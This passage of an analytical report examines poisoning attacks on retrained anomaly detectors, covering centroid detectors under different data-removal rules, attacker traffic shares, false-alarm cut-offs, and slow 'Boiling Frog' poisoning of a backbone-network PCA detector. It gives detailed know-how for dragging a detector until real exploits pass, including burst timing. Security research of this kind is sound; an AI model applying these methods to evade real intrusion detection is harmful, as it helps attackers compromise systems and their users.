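As the detector ages, the attack becomes harder in the same proportion. If the attacker can't increase the flow of data, then after one year of operation he needs another 1.7 years to move the centre one radius, even if he controls every new point. An operator who discards the old data and restarts with 1,000 recent points makes the detector adapt quickly again, but also reduces the attacker's effort to what is needed against 1,000 points.

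Kloft and Laskov view the result less favourably than Nelson does. In an earlier version of their analysis, they say the exponential effort is unsurprising, because each new point counts for less as the training set grows. In the 2012 version they call the result optimistic but "not quite useful", since a detector that keeps all its data loses the ability to follow change, which is the main purpose of retraining. The reason to discard old data is that they keep the centre where it was. Saving storage is not a reason, because a centroid detector can update its mean from the old mean and a count of the points.

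## What changes when the detector discards old data?

A detector that discards old data can keep up with changes in normal behaviour, but an attacker needs far fewer points to move its centre. Kloft and Laskov found that the number of points needed grows in proportion to the distance the centre moves, not exponentially.

Discarding old data can make a detector noticeably better at finding anomalies. *MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that condenses each incoming record into a short list of numbers and keeps a fixed number of these lists in memory. A record gets a high anomaly score if it lies far from its nearest stored neighbour. Only records with low scores enter the memory, so this is a form of bootstrapping retraining. Each new entry replaces the oldest one.

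Bhatia and colleagues tried several ways of updating the memory on KDDCUP99, a popular intrusion-detection benchmark. They measured the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal record. This was 0.938 when the memory never changed, 0.946 when each update replaced a random entry, and 0.980 when each update replaced the oldest entry. Replacing the oldest entry misranked about two thirds fewer pairs than never updating. They explain that this keeps the memory an accurate reflection of recent data.

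### Four ways to choose what to remove

Suppose the detector keeps exactly n points, and n is its window. Whenever it accepts a new point x, it has to remove an old one, and the centre moves from c to

c + (x − x_old) / n

The shift now depends on the removed point as well as the new one. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for choosing it:

- Remove the oldest point, so that the training set is a sliding window over the last n accepted points.
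- Remove a point at random.
- Remove the stored point nearest to the new one, which is meant to keep the training set varied.
- Remove the current mean. There is usually no stored point at that position, so the detector simply subtracts one copy of the mean from the total before it adds the new point.

A detector that removes the mean needs to store only its centre, while a detector using any of the other three rules must store all n points. The analysis assumes, as before, that the attacker knows the detector's state and supplies every new point, and that the detector retrains after each one.

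### Removing the mean or a random point

If the detector removes the mean, x_old equals c and the update becomes c + (x − c)/n. The best attack point is still the one on the boundary in the direction of the target, c + ra. It moves the centre by r/n, or 1/n of a radius, and the next attack point moves it by the same amount again. After m attack points, the displacement is

D = m/n

The training set never grows, so the steps stay the same size, whereas they shrink in a detector that keeps everything. With n = 1,000, moving the centre three radii takes 3,000 points, compared with at least 19,086 if the detector discards nothing. That is five minutes instead of 32 at ten points a second, or 125 days instead of more than two years at one point an hour.

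Each retraining multiplies the weight of all earlier data by 1 − 1/n, so the original legitimate data have less and less influence on the centre. After n attack points, they account for about 37 per cent of the weight in the mean, and after 3n, about 5 per cent.

Placing points badly sets the attacker back much less when the detector discards old data. If each point moves the centre only half as far as an ideal point would, the attacker needs twice as many, so moving the centre three radii takes 6,000 points. It takes about 402,000 if the detector keeps everything.

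Random removal gives the same result on average. The expected position of a randomly chosen training point is the mean of the training set, so the expected shift per attack point is again r/n, and the expected displacement after m attack points is m/n radii. An attacker could be unlucky, but a rough calculation suggests that luck matters little. With n = 1,000, the displacement after 3,000 attack points would usually be between 2.9 and 3.1 radii.

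### The sliding window

Kloft and Laskov discuss removing the oldest point only briefly. In a 2010 technical report on the same analysis, they call this rule "essentially equivalent" to removing the mean, because in both cases the attacker knows in advance what the detector will remove. They make the same argument more cautiously in their 2012 paper. The displacement does grow linearly in the long run under both rules, but at different speeds. The calculation below, which is original to this report, gives a long-run speed of 2/(n + 1) radii per point for removing the oldest point, about twice as fast as removing the mean.

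Suppose the attack has gone on long enough for the attacker's own points to fill the window, and that the centre now moves v radii with each new point. The attacker places each point one radius ahead of the current centre. The detector then retrains and the centre moves forward by v, so the newest point is 1 − v ahead of it. The n points in the window are v apart, which puts their mean (n − 1)v/2 behind the newest one. These are two expressions for the same distance, so

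(n − 1)v/2 = 1 − v, and therefore v = 2/(n + 1)

The two rules compute the centre from data of different ages. In a full sliding window, the average point is about n/2 arrivals old. When the detector removes the mean, old points lose influence gradually but never completely, and the average age, weighted by influence, is about n. Older data keep the centre farther back, so the attacker can't place the next point as far forward.

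The attack doesn't start at full speed. While the first n attack points come in, the points that drop out are honest ones, which lie on average at the original centre. An attack point lies D + 1 radii from there, so it moves the centre by (D + 1)/n. The displacement therefore grows like compound interest:

D = (1 + 1/n)^m − 1, for m up to n

After n points, the displacement is about 1.72 radii. The attacker's early points then start to drop out, and the displacement soon grows at a constant speed. After m points, it is close to 2m/n − 1/3 radii.

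The attacker can't improve on this by placing early points short of the boundary. The centre is the average of the points in the window, so placing a point farther forward moves the boundary forward and lets later points go farther.

The table below gives the number of ideally placed points the attacker needs when the window holds 1,000 points. The first column of results repeats the minimum for a detector that starts with 1,000 points and discards nothing.

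| Displacement needed (radii) | Discard nothing | Remove the mean | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 406 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 2,669 |

The choice of rule makes little difference for a target just outside the boundary and an enormous difference for a distant one.

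### Removing the nearest point

Removing the stored point nearest to the new one looks like a better defence. An attacker usually sends many similar points, so each new one should replace an earlier one rather than the varied legitimate data.

The rule stops the simple attack. Suppose the attacker places a point on the boundary in the direction of the target, which moves the centre by a small distance g. His next point, placed the same way, lies only g farther out, so its nearest neighbour is his previous point. The detector replaces the previous point with the new one, and the centre moves by g/n. Each later step is n times smaller than the one before, so the attack practically stops.

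Kloft and Laskov found a way round this. The attacker divides the space into cells, one for each stored point, so that every position belongs to the cell of the stored point nearest to it. (Mathematicians call these Voronoi cells.) A new point that lands in a cell replaces the stored point there, so he can choose which point to remove by choosing a cell. For each stored point xⱼ he looks for the position x that makes

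(x − xⱼ) · a

as large as possible, where a is the direction towards the target. The position must lie in the cell of xⱼ and within one radius of the centre. The answer is usually a corner of the cell, or a spot where the cell meets the decision boundary. He solves this problem for all n cells and sends the point that gives the largest gain. Standard optimisation software can do this efficiently, because the walls of the cells are flat and only the decision boundary is curved.

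The attacker also has to avoid stranding old points. As the centre moves, a stored point's cell can end up entirely outside the boundary. The detector accepts nothing there, so it can never replace that point, which then holds the centre back permanently. If the attacker's best move would strand a point, he replaces that point first.

This strategy picks the best single move at each step. Kloft and Laskov could not work out the best sequence of moves, so a cleverer attacker might do better than their results suggest.

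Kloft and Laskov tested the strategy in a simulation. Each run began with 100 points from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and a radius chosen so that the expected false-positive rate was at most 0.001. The attacker then sent 500 points in a randomly chosen direction. They varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 100 and averaged each result over ten runs.

The displacement grew linearly in every case, and faster in more dimensions. In low dimensions, the centre moved about as far as the bound allows for a detector that discards nothing, which is 1.8 radii after 500 points. In high dimensions, the 2012 paper reports that removing the nearest point was even less secure than removing the mean, which would allow five radii. (The shorter conference version by Kloft and Laskov says only that it approached that level.)

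The number of dimensions matters because it determines how far apart the stored points are. In the two-dimensional simulation, the radius is about 3.7, and a point near the middle of the data has a neighbour roughly 0.1 away. The cells there are tiny, so an attack point can't land far from the point it replaces. In 100 dimensions, the radius is about 12.2 and a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 12 away, so an attack point can lie far ahead of the point it replaces and still be closer to it than to any other stored point.

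Kloft and Laskov give a rough estimate of the effect. They treat each cell as a ball of radius ρ and assume that n such balls fill the detector's sphere of radius r. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, so rᵈ is about nρᵈ, which gives

ρ ≈ r / n^(1/d)

Each attack point moves one stored point by about ρ, and so moves the centre by ρ/n. For n = 100, the formula gives these values:

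| Dimensions | Size of a cell (ρ/r) | Estimated displacement after 500 points (radii) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 4.8 |

The estimate predicts the trend correctly, but its values are inaccurate. It is too low for two dimensions, and it can never exceed the speed under the rule that removes the mean, although the speed in the simulation did. One likely reason is that an attack point can replace a stored point behind the centre, which moves the centre by more than 1/n of a radius.

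Extra dimensions stop helping the attacker once they outnumber the training points. Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker can always find a best attack point by combining the training points with the direction of the target. With 100 training points, at most 101 dimensions are useful, however many features the detector measures.

### The attack on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov then tried the attack on real data. Over ten days, they recorded 145,069 HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to ask for pages, to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. The requests averaged 489 bytes in length. They used a random sample of 2,950 as their honest data. For malicious data, they used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, to generate 69 attacks from 20 real exploits. They edited the attacks to resemble ordinary requests, for instance by inserting the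 address of a real web server.

The detector counted three-byte sequences, and it worked well before anyone attacked its training. It scored 0.987 on a scale where 1 means perfect detection, measured only at false-positive rates below 1 per cent. Counting single bytes instead gave a score of 0.913.

The detector has millions of features, but real requests occupy only a small part of that space. In a sample of 1,000 requests, 250 directions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation. The theory still predicted fast progress for the attack, because 250 directions are enough for it to approach the speed it reaches when the detector removes the mean.

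For each exploit, Kloft and Laskov started with 250 honest requests and set the radius to give a false-positive rate of 0.001 on them. They sent attack points until the detector accepted the exploit. They tested only the rule that removes the nearest point, because they considered the others trivial to attack.

All 20 exploits got past the detector. The attacker had to replace 2 to 35 per cent of the training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, depending on the exploit. The 2010 technical report gives the lower end as 0 per cent, which would mean at least one exploit passed with almost no poisoning.

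The centre moved about half as fast as it would when a detector removes the mean and the attacker places his points ideally. This was partly because the attacker had to approximate his points by joining real requests. Another obstacle was that the detector rescales every request to the same length in feature space, because differences in request size would otherwise spoil its accuracy. Attack points must therefore lie on the surface of a sphere, but the ideal points usually don't. Kloft and Laskov moved each candidate to the nearest place on that surface and discarded those that then lay outside the boundary or in the wrong cell.

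The experiment shows that the attack works with real requests, but we can learn little from it about the harm done by forgetting, because the exploits started close to the boundary. In a related measurement with 1,000 training requests, typical distances for the 20 exploits ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 radii. With 250 training points, moving the centre 0.18 radii takes 45 ideal points if the detector removes the mean and about 50 if it discards nothing.

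Discarding old data makes more difference the longer the detector has been running. The server received about 14,500 requests a day, so a window of 250 requests covers about 25 minutes of traffic. A detector that had kept all ten days of traffic would hold 145,069 requests, and an attacker would need about 28,600 points to move its centre 0.18 radii. If the detector instead used a window of 250 and removed the mean, the attacker would still need only 45.

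### Adapting quickly and resisting drift

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to legitimate change. If a detector starts with 1,000 points and keeps everything, the attacker needs 19,086 points to shift it by three radii. A sliding window would have to hold about 11,450 points to require as many.

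The choice of removal rule involves a similar trade-off. Suppose normal behaviour shifts once, by a distance small enough for the detector to accept all the new data. A sliding window of 1,000 has adapted completely after 1,000 new points. A detector that removes the mean has covered 63 per cent of the shift by then, and needs about 3,000 points to cover 95 per cent. The sliding window adapts faster because it relies on newer data, which also makes it easier to attack.

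When honest data drift steadily, the fastest drift the detector can follow equals the fastest speed at which an attacker can drag it. Suppose all honest points sit at one position, which moves v radii with each arrival. The centre of a sliding window of n points then lags v(n + 1)/2 radii behind the newest point. The detector accepts new data only while this lag is at most one radius, so both speeds are 2/(n + 1) radii per arrival. For a detector that removes the mean, the same calculation gives 1/n for both. No choice of n therefore lets either detector follow honest drift at a given speed and still resist an attacker who moves it that fast. Real honest data are also spread out, so the detector starts to reject some of them at lower speeds, whereas the attacker can put every point exactly on the boundary.

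Bhatia and colleagues reach a similar limit by a different argument. They assume that the data follow a normal distribution whose mean moves steadily. Old data then stop resembling new data once the mean has moved about twice the typical distance between a point and the mean. A memory that reaches farther back contains outdated examples, and the detector may accept an anomaly because it resembles one of them. The useful size of the memory is therefore proportional to the spread of the data divided by the speed of the drift.

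The best memory size in these tests depended heavily on the dataset. On KDDCUP99, the detector scored highest, at 0.980, with 256 stored records, and its score fell to 0.811 with 1,024. On NSL-KDD, a revised version of KDDCUP99 without the many duplicate records, larger memories kept improving the score, which reached 0.991 with 16,384 records, the largest size tested.

When normal traffic follows a regular cycle, Bhatia and colleagues recommend a memory that covers at least one full cycle, so that the detector doesn't flag changes that recur every day. For the Fraunhofer server, one day means a window of about 14,500 requests. With a sliding window of that size, an attacker needs about 2,400 ideal attack points to move the detector's centre 0.18 radii, far enough for it to accept the most distant of the 20 exploits. At ten requests a second, the attacker could send them in four minutes,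 during which the server would normally receive about 40 requests.

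## What if the attacker supplies only part of the data?

The calculations so far assume that the attacker sends every new point, but a web server under attack still receives requests from its ordinary users. Kloft and Laskov also analysed an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the incoming data. They found that, on average, the centre then moves only a limited distance, however long the attack lasts.

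### Where the centre comes to rest

The detector in this analysis keeps n points and removes their mean at each update. Each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from honest users otherwise. The mean of the honest data stays at the original centre, and we assume for now that the detector accepts all honest points. The attacker's best strategy is still to place each point on the boundary in the direction of the target.

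Suppose the centre has already moved D radii. An attack point lies one radius ahead of it, so accepting that point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest point lies on average D radii behind, so it moves the centre back by D/n. The expected change per arrival, in radii, is therefore

[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

The push from the attacker is the same at every displacement, but the pull from honest data grows as the centre moves away from them. The two cancel when

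D = ν / (1 − ν)

The attacker can hold the centre only a limited distance from where it started. In radii, this limit equals the number of attack points per honest point. Below the limit the centre tends to move forward, and above it the centre tends to move back. With 5 per cent of the data, an attacker can hold the centre at 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 radii. With 20 per cent he can hold it at 0.25 radii, and with half the data at one full radius.

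Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i arrivals is

D = (ν / (1 − ν)) · [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i]

If n = 1,000 and the attacker supplies 5 per cent of arrivals, the centre moves nine tenths of the way to the limit in about 2,400 arrivals, about 120 of them attack points. After that, sending more points at the same share gains the attacker almost nothing.

The window size n affects only how fast the centre approaches the limit. In a detector that discards nothing, the centre approaches the same limit, but it takes about 10,300 arrivals to cover the same nine tenths of the distance if the detector starts with 1,000 points. Discarding old data greatly helps an attacker who controls all the data, but it doesn't change which targets an attacker with a fixed share can eventually reach.

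The attacker cannot reach a target more than ν/(1 − ν) radii outside the original boundary. Kloft and Laskov misstate this condition in their 2012 paper, where the attack fails if the target's distance from the original centre is *less* than ν/(1 − ν). The inequality should point the other way, and the distance should be measured from the boundary. Equivalently, the attack fails if the target is more than 1/(1 − ν) radii from the centre. Their 2010 conference paper correctly states that the attack fails if the attacker's share is below a critical value.

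Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in a two-dimensional simulation with an attacker's share of 5 per cent, a window of 100,000 points and 500,000 arrivals. The average displacement over ten runs followed the predicted curve closely. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the proof, including that the detector accepts every honest point.

They analysed only the detector that removes the mean. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and a sliding window also settles at ν/(1 − ν). They expected removal of the nearest point to differ only by a constant factor. That seems doubtful, because under that rule a new honest point often replaces an honest neighbour, which leaves the attacker's points in place and hardly pulls the centre back.

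### The share that real exploits need

Turning the formula round gives the smallest share with which an attacker can reach a target D radii outside the boundary:

ν = D / (1 + D)

Kloft and Laskov calculated this critical share for the 20 exploits they had used against the Fraunhofer web traffic. They trained the detector on 1,000 random honest requests, set the radius for a false-positive rate of 0.001, and measured how far outside the boundary each exploit lay. They took the median over the variants of each exploit and averaged over ten repetitions. The last column below, which is not part of their results, converts each share into requests per day, given that the server received about 14,500 honest requests a day.

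| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary (radii) | Critical share | Attack requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 840 |
| AWStats | 0.067 | 6.3% | 970 |
| Barracuda | 0.073 | 6.8% | 1,060 |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 1,410 |
| Pajax | 0.107 | 9.7% | 1,550 |
| The other 15 | 0.153 to 0.179 | 13.2% to 15.2% | 2,220 to 2,600 |

(The text of the 2012 paper gives the range as 5 to 20 per cent, but no exploit needed more than 15.2.)

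Kloft and Laskov think these shares could be a serious obstacle on a highly visible site, because the attacker would have to generate so much traffic. On a site with 100 million honest requests a day, the attacker would have to sustain between 67 and 207 requests a second, depending on the exploit. On the server they studied, fewer than two requests a minute would have been enough for any of the 20 exploits.

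They then simulated the attack for two of the exploits. For the farthest, a flaw in the WebDAV feature of a Microsoft web server, the formula predicts a critical share of 15.2 per cent. The attack failed with 5, 10 and 14 per cent of the data and succeeded with 16. For the nearest, ALT-N WebAdmin, the formula predicts 5.5 per cent, and the attack failed with 4.5 per cent and succeeded with 6. The 4.5 per cent figure comes from the graph in the 2012 paper. The text gives "0.45", but an attacker with 45 per cent of the data could move the centre 0.82 radii, 14 times as far as this exploit requires.

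The agreement is good for such a simple formula, but the formula gives only the average displacement. The actual centre wanders around that average because honest and attack points arrive in random order. Kloft and Laskov prove that the wandering disappears as the window grows, but a rough calculation shows that it still matters for a window of 1,000. An attacker who supplies 4.5 per cent of the data holds the centre at 0.047 radii on average, and the centre typically strays about 0.005 radii either way. To reach the nearest exploit, it has to stray 0.011 radii in the right direction. At the Fraunhofer server's rate of traffic this would probably happen within a few days, whereas the simulation stopped after about ten windows of data. With a window of 14,500 the average displacement is the same, but the centre typically strays only 0.0013 radii, so the attack would practically never succeed.

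### Sending the attack in a burst

In the model, each arriving point has the same chance of being an attack point, so attack points are spread evenly through the traffic. A real attacker can choose when to send them, and the timing matters a great deal.

With a window of 1,000, a run of 179 ideal attack points moves the centre 0.179 radii, enough for the farthest exploit, if hardly any honest data arrive in between. At ten requests a second the burst takes 18 seconds, during which the Fraunhofer server would normally receive three honest requests. Over the whole day the attacker sends 1.2 per cent of the traffic, compared with the 15.2 per cent in the table. Honest requests gradually move the centre back after the burst, but the attacker has time to send the exploit first.

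The critical share is therefore a share of the traffic over short periods, and an operator who looks at daily totals can be badly misled. Suppose the operator could hold the attacker to 5 per cent of every block of 1,000 arrivals. The attacker could send all 50 points together at the start of each block, and the centre would peak at about 0.08 radii instead of 0.053. If the limit applied to every block of 100 arrivals, the peak would fall to 0.055.

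An operator usually can't limit the attacker's share of the data directly, since attack points aren't labelled. Honest traffic limits that share on a busy site, but the same site may have very little honest traffic at four in the morning. Kloft and Laskov themselves consider a limit on the attacker's share insufficient as a defence, because it is passive.

### How the attack pushes honest data out

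In the analysis so far, the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre moves. Under bootstrapping retraining, some honest points fall outside the boundary as it moves towards the target. The detector flags and discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back.

If the detector still accepts a fraction q of the honest data, a rough estimate of the new balance is

D ≈ ν / ((1 − ν)q)

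With 10 per cent of the data and q = 1, the attacker can hold the centre at 0.11 radii. If the detector accepts only half the honest data, the estimate doubles to 0.22, because the rule meant to protect the training set is rejecting honest data that would pull the centre back.

This is only an approximation, because the fraction q falls as the centre moves. The estimate also assumes that the mean of the remaining honest points stays at the original centre, but the detector discards the honest points farthest from the target, which would have pulled the centre back the most, and the ones it keeps lie closer to the new centre.

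How much this helps the attacker depends on how many honest points lie near the boundary. The following original calculation compares two invented cases. In the first, honest points have a single feature that follows a bell curve, and the detector initially flags 0.1 per cent of them. In the second, honest points are spread evenly over a disc that just fills the initial boundary.

For the disc, once the centre has moved a distance D, the detector accepts only the honest points in the overlap between the old disc and the new one. The overlap is symmetrical, so its mean lies halfway between the two centres. Each accepted honest point therefore pulls the centre back by D/2n on average, half as much as before, and fewer honest points are accepted. The table shows where the centre settles, in radii, when the window is large enough for random wandering to be negligible.

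| Attacker's share | Detector accepts all honest data | Bell curve | Even disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.26 | no limit |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.48 | no limit |
| 50% | 1.00 | no limit | no limit |

When the attacker supplies 10 per cent of the data on the disc, the detector still accepts 83 per cent of honest data once the centre stops moving. Putting q = 0.83 into the rough estimate gives 0.13 radii, half the correct figure, so the estimate can greatly understate how far the attacker moves the centre.

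If the attacker supplies more than a certain share of the data, the centre never settles. As the centre moves, the total pull from honest data first grows, because each point pulls harder, and then shrinks, because the detector accepts fewer of those points. If the attacker's push is stronger than the largest pull the honest data can produce, the centre keeps moving until the detector rejects all the honest data. From then on, the detector learns only from the attacker's data. The share needed is about 17 per cent for the disc and about 34 per cent for the bell curve.

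The Fraunhofer traffic seems to have behaved more like the bell curve, at least for small displacements. The critical shares in those simulations were close to the values given by a formula that ignores rejected honest data, which would be unlikely if many requests had lain just inside the boundary.

### Stopping when false alarms rise

Honest points that fall outside the boundary show up as false alarms, so the attack produces a warning sign. Kloft and Laskov propose a cut-off: the operator monitors the false-positive rate, and if it exceeds a chosen value α, the detector stops learning from new data and goes back to an earlier, safe state. In the mathematical model the safe state is the original centre. The 2010 technical report adds that the interruption is temporary. (The formal definition in both versions has its inequality the wrong way round, so that, read literally, the detector would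 reset when the rate is low.)

The cut-off limits how much honest data the attack can remove. At most a fraction α goes missing, so at least 1 − α of the honest points still pull the centre back. In the worst case all the missing points come from the side away from the target, a full radius from the honest mean. Their absence then weakens the average pull by a further α. The balance becomes

ν = (1 − ν)[(1 − α)D − α]

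and solving it for D gives the upper limit that Kloft and Laskov prove for the expected displacement:

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With α = 0 this is the earlier formula. The other columns show what tolerating some false alarms costs, in radii:

| Attacker's share | α = 0 | α = 0.5% | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.170 |
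| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.316 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.105 |

A strict cut-off hardly raises the limit, but a cut-off of 5 per cent doubles it for an attacker who supplies a small share of the data. The critical shares reported for the 20 exploits, below which the proof rules out success on average, assume α = 0. Setting α to 0.5 per cent lowers the critical share from 5.5 to 5.0 per cent for the nearest exploit and from 15.2 to 14.8 per cent for the farthest. All four failed attacks in the simulations used shares below these lower figures.

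The proof covers every distribution that meets its assumptions, so the cut-off may do better for a particular one. In the bell-curve example, the false-positive rate reaches 0.5 per cent when the centre has moved about 0.22 radii. If the operator measures the rate accurately and often, the cut-off stops any attacker at that point, even one who controls nearly all the data. This keeps the centre from drifting indefinitely and is a strong guarantee against distant targets. But all 20 exploits lie closer than 0.22 radii, so an attacker with enough traffic would get any of them accepted before the false-positive rate reached 0.5 per cent.

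### Choosing the cut-off and living with it

If the cut-off is too low, the detector will hardly ever learn. To find a workable value, Kloft and Laskov mixed honest requests with an attack aimed at the farthest exploit. The false-positive rate began at about 0.001, and they measured it throughout the attack using 500 honest requests held out of training. For each share of attack data, they recorded the highest rate over 10,000 arrivals and ten runs. They concluded that a cut-off of 0.005, five times the initial rate, would not disrupt normal operation.

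Five hundred requests are too few to measure the false-alarm rate reliably in daily use. A rate of 0.005 corresponds to 2.5 requests, so three flagged requests are enough to stop the learning. If the true rate is still 0.001, about 1.4 per cent of batches will reach three by chance. A server with 14,500 requests a day would fill 29 batches, so the detector would stop learning without cause every two or three days. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before training on it. In a full day's traffic the operator would expect about 15 false alarms and would stop the learning only at 73, which will practically never happen by chance. However, the detector would always be up to a day behind.

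A larger sample doesn't tell the operator which alarms are false. All 500 test requests in the experiment were known to be honest, but on a live server a flagged request may be unusual but harmless, or it may be a real intrusion, so somebody has to check. The operator could instead keep testing the detector on an old collection of verified requests, but that collection goes out of date just as the detector does.

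Honest change also triggers the cut-off. In the bell-curve example, the false-positive rate is the same whether an attacker moves the centre 0.22 radii away from the honest data or the honest data move 0.22 radii away from the centre. If normal behaviour suddenly shifts by 0.3 radii, about 1.1 per cent of honest data fall outside the boundary. Without the cut-off, a detector that removes the mean would cover almost two thirds of the shift within roughly one window of new data, and the rate would drop back to about 0.2 per cent. With the cut-off at 0.5 per cent, the detector stops learning and the rate stays at 1.1 per cent until someone intervenes. Restoring the original centre can make this worse, because that centre may predate behaviour the detector had already learned. A more recent safe state fits current behaviour better, but an attacker may already have influenced it.

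An attacker can also use the cut-off to stop the detector from learning, with few requests. If the operator counts every alarm as false, about 60 obviously abnormal requests a day would raise the Fraunhofer server's false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, whereas moving the centre to the farthest exploit with an evenly spread attack takes 2,600. The abnormal requests never enter the training set, but the detector is not updated as normal traffic changes, so false alarms slowly accumulate. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send nonsense data until the operator turns a system off, but do not analyse such attacks.

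In Nelson's tests of SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from users' mail, attackers who controlled only 1 per cent of the training messages caused enough false positives to make the filter unusable. SpamBayes is a different kind of learner from a centroid detector, and the attackers' messages did enter its training set, so the figure can't be applied precisely to a centroid detector. But an operator can't assume that attackers will always try to keep the false-positive rate low.

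### The assumptions that remain

The analysis with the cut-off assumes that honest data are spread symmetrically about their mean along the line towards the target. Kloft and Laskov need this so that resetting the detector to its original centre does not, on average, help the attacker. A normal distribution centred on the detector meets the condition, but data can lose their symmetry when a kernel function maps them into another space. Kloft and Laskov respond that the limits were still accurate in their experiments. Those experiments used a linear kernel, which leaves the geometry of the data unchanged, so they provide no evidence about the more flexible kernels for which the problem arises. The assumption is probably the least worrying one in practice, because a reset can never take the centre closer to the target than it was at the start.

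A more serious assumption is that the mean of the honest data never changes. The limit ν/(1 − ν) is measured from the current mean. If evening traffic lies 0.05 radii closer to the farthest exploit than morning traffic, and the detector follows this change, the attacker has to shift it only another 0.129 radii. By waiting for evening, he can reduce the share of the data he needs to supply from 15.2 to 11.4 per cent. Detectors are retrained because normal behaviour changes, but the experiments couldn't show the effect of such changes because they drew honest requests at random from a single fixed collection.

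The assumption of a fixed radius may be the hardest to maintain, because operators tune the radius by hand in response to alarms. An attack that pushes honest data outside the boundary causes alarms that would lead an operator to widen it. If the operator increases the radius by 10 per cent, the boundary immediately moves out by 0.1 original radii, and each attack point can now lie 1.1 original radii from the centre. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data can then get inputs accepted up to 0.158 radii outside the original boundary, compared with 0.053 before. On average, this puts eight of the 20 exploits within the attacker's reach, compared with none at the original radius.

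## Has this drift been shown in network and industrial monitoring?

This drift has been shown, but only in experiments. Between 2009 and 2022, researchers slowly poisoned three different systems that filter their own input: a detector of unusual traffic on a national research network, a scheme that lets computers estimate how far apart they are, and a neural detector of false sensor readings in a water plant. Small, repeated changes got past the filter in all three. Results were most mixed for the water plant, where two papers that share two authors reached opposite conclusions.

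These results are several years old. The 2026 tests by Ozbek and colleagues involved no retraining, so they couldn't show drift.

### Backbone traffic, retrained every week

Abilene was a backbone network that carried traffic between 12 sites in the United States over 15 links. Its operators wanted to notice when traffic from one site to another surged, for example in a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with requests. However, they could easily measure only the total traffic on each link, which combined the flows between many pairs of sites.

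In 2004 Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector for this problem based on principal component analysis. Every five minutes the operator records 54 numbers, one for each direction of each link and one for the traffic entering and leaving each site. Most of them rise and fall together over the day, so the measurements lie close to a flat surface with far fewer than 54 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation.

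The detector treats the surface spanned by these four directions as normal and measures how far each new point x lies from it:

flag x if ‖(x − c) − P(x − c)‖² > Q

Here c is the mean of the training data, P projects a point onto the four directions, and Q is a threshold.

A surge in one flow moves the point in a direction that depends on the flow's route. The detector measures the whole surge if that direction is at right angles to the normal surface, but only half of it if the direction is at 30 degrees to the surface. For two of the 144 flows, those between Chicago and Los Angeles, the direction lay so close to the surface that a large attack could go unnoticed even after clean training. An attacker who wants to flood a different route has to tilt the surface towards that route's direction.

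In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed both an attack that causes this drift and a defence against it. Nelson gives the details in his thesis. The attacker sends junk traffic, called chaff, along the route they plan to flood later. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, and principal component analysis selects the directions with the most variation. An attacker who can see only one incoming link adds more chaff when that link is already busy.

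Nelson first tested the effect of poisoning a single training week. After clean training, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of simulated floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, the detector missed 28 per cent. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise this to 38 per cent with the same amount of chaff. With 20 per cent chaff, the detector did little better than guessing.

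A sudden increase in traffic might attract attention, so Nelson also tested a slow version. He called it the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water gradually heating up. Each week, the detector checks the previous week's traffic and discards every five-minute measurement it flags, including any honest traffic in it. It then retrains only on the rest of that week's data.

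Each week the attacker adds a little more extra traffic, called chaff. The table shows how often the detector then missed a flood and how much of the chaff it kept out of its training data.

| Weekly growth | Floods missed | Chaff rejected each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | About 5% |
| 2% | More than 50% after ten weeks | About 5% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% |
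| 15% | More than 70% after three weeks | High at first, about 5% after a month |

The filter let through about 95 per cent of the chaff in the three slower attacks. At first it rejected much more of the chaff in the fastest attack, but not enough to stop it, and after a month the poisoned detector no longer flagged the chaff.

The slow attack makes each week's change smaller, but it doesn't seem to save the attacker much traffic overall. Nelson compares an immediate increase of 18 per cent, which makes the detector miss half the floods, with a 5 per cent increase "spread across three weeks". But growth of 5 per cent a week comes to about 16 per cent after three weeks, and 2 per cent a week comes to about 22 per cent after ten. This comparison is rough, because the one-week and multi-week tests used different data. (It also takes the growth rate as the weekly rise in total traffic on the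 attacked links, as Nelson does when he reports the results. Elsewhere he applies the rate to the chaff alone.)

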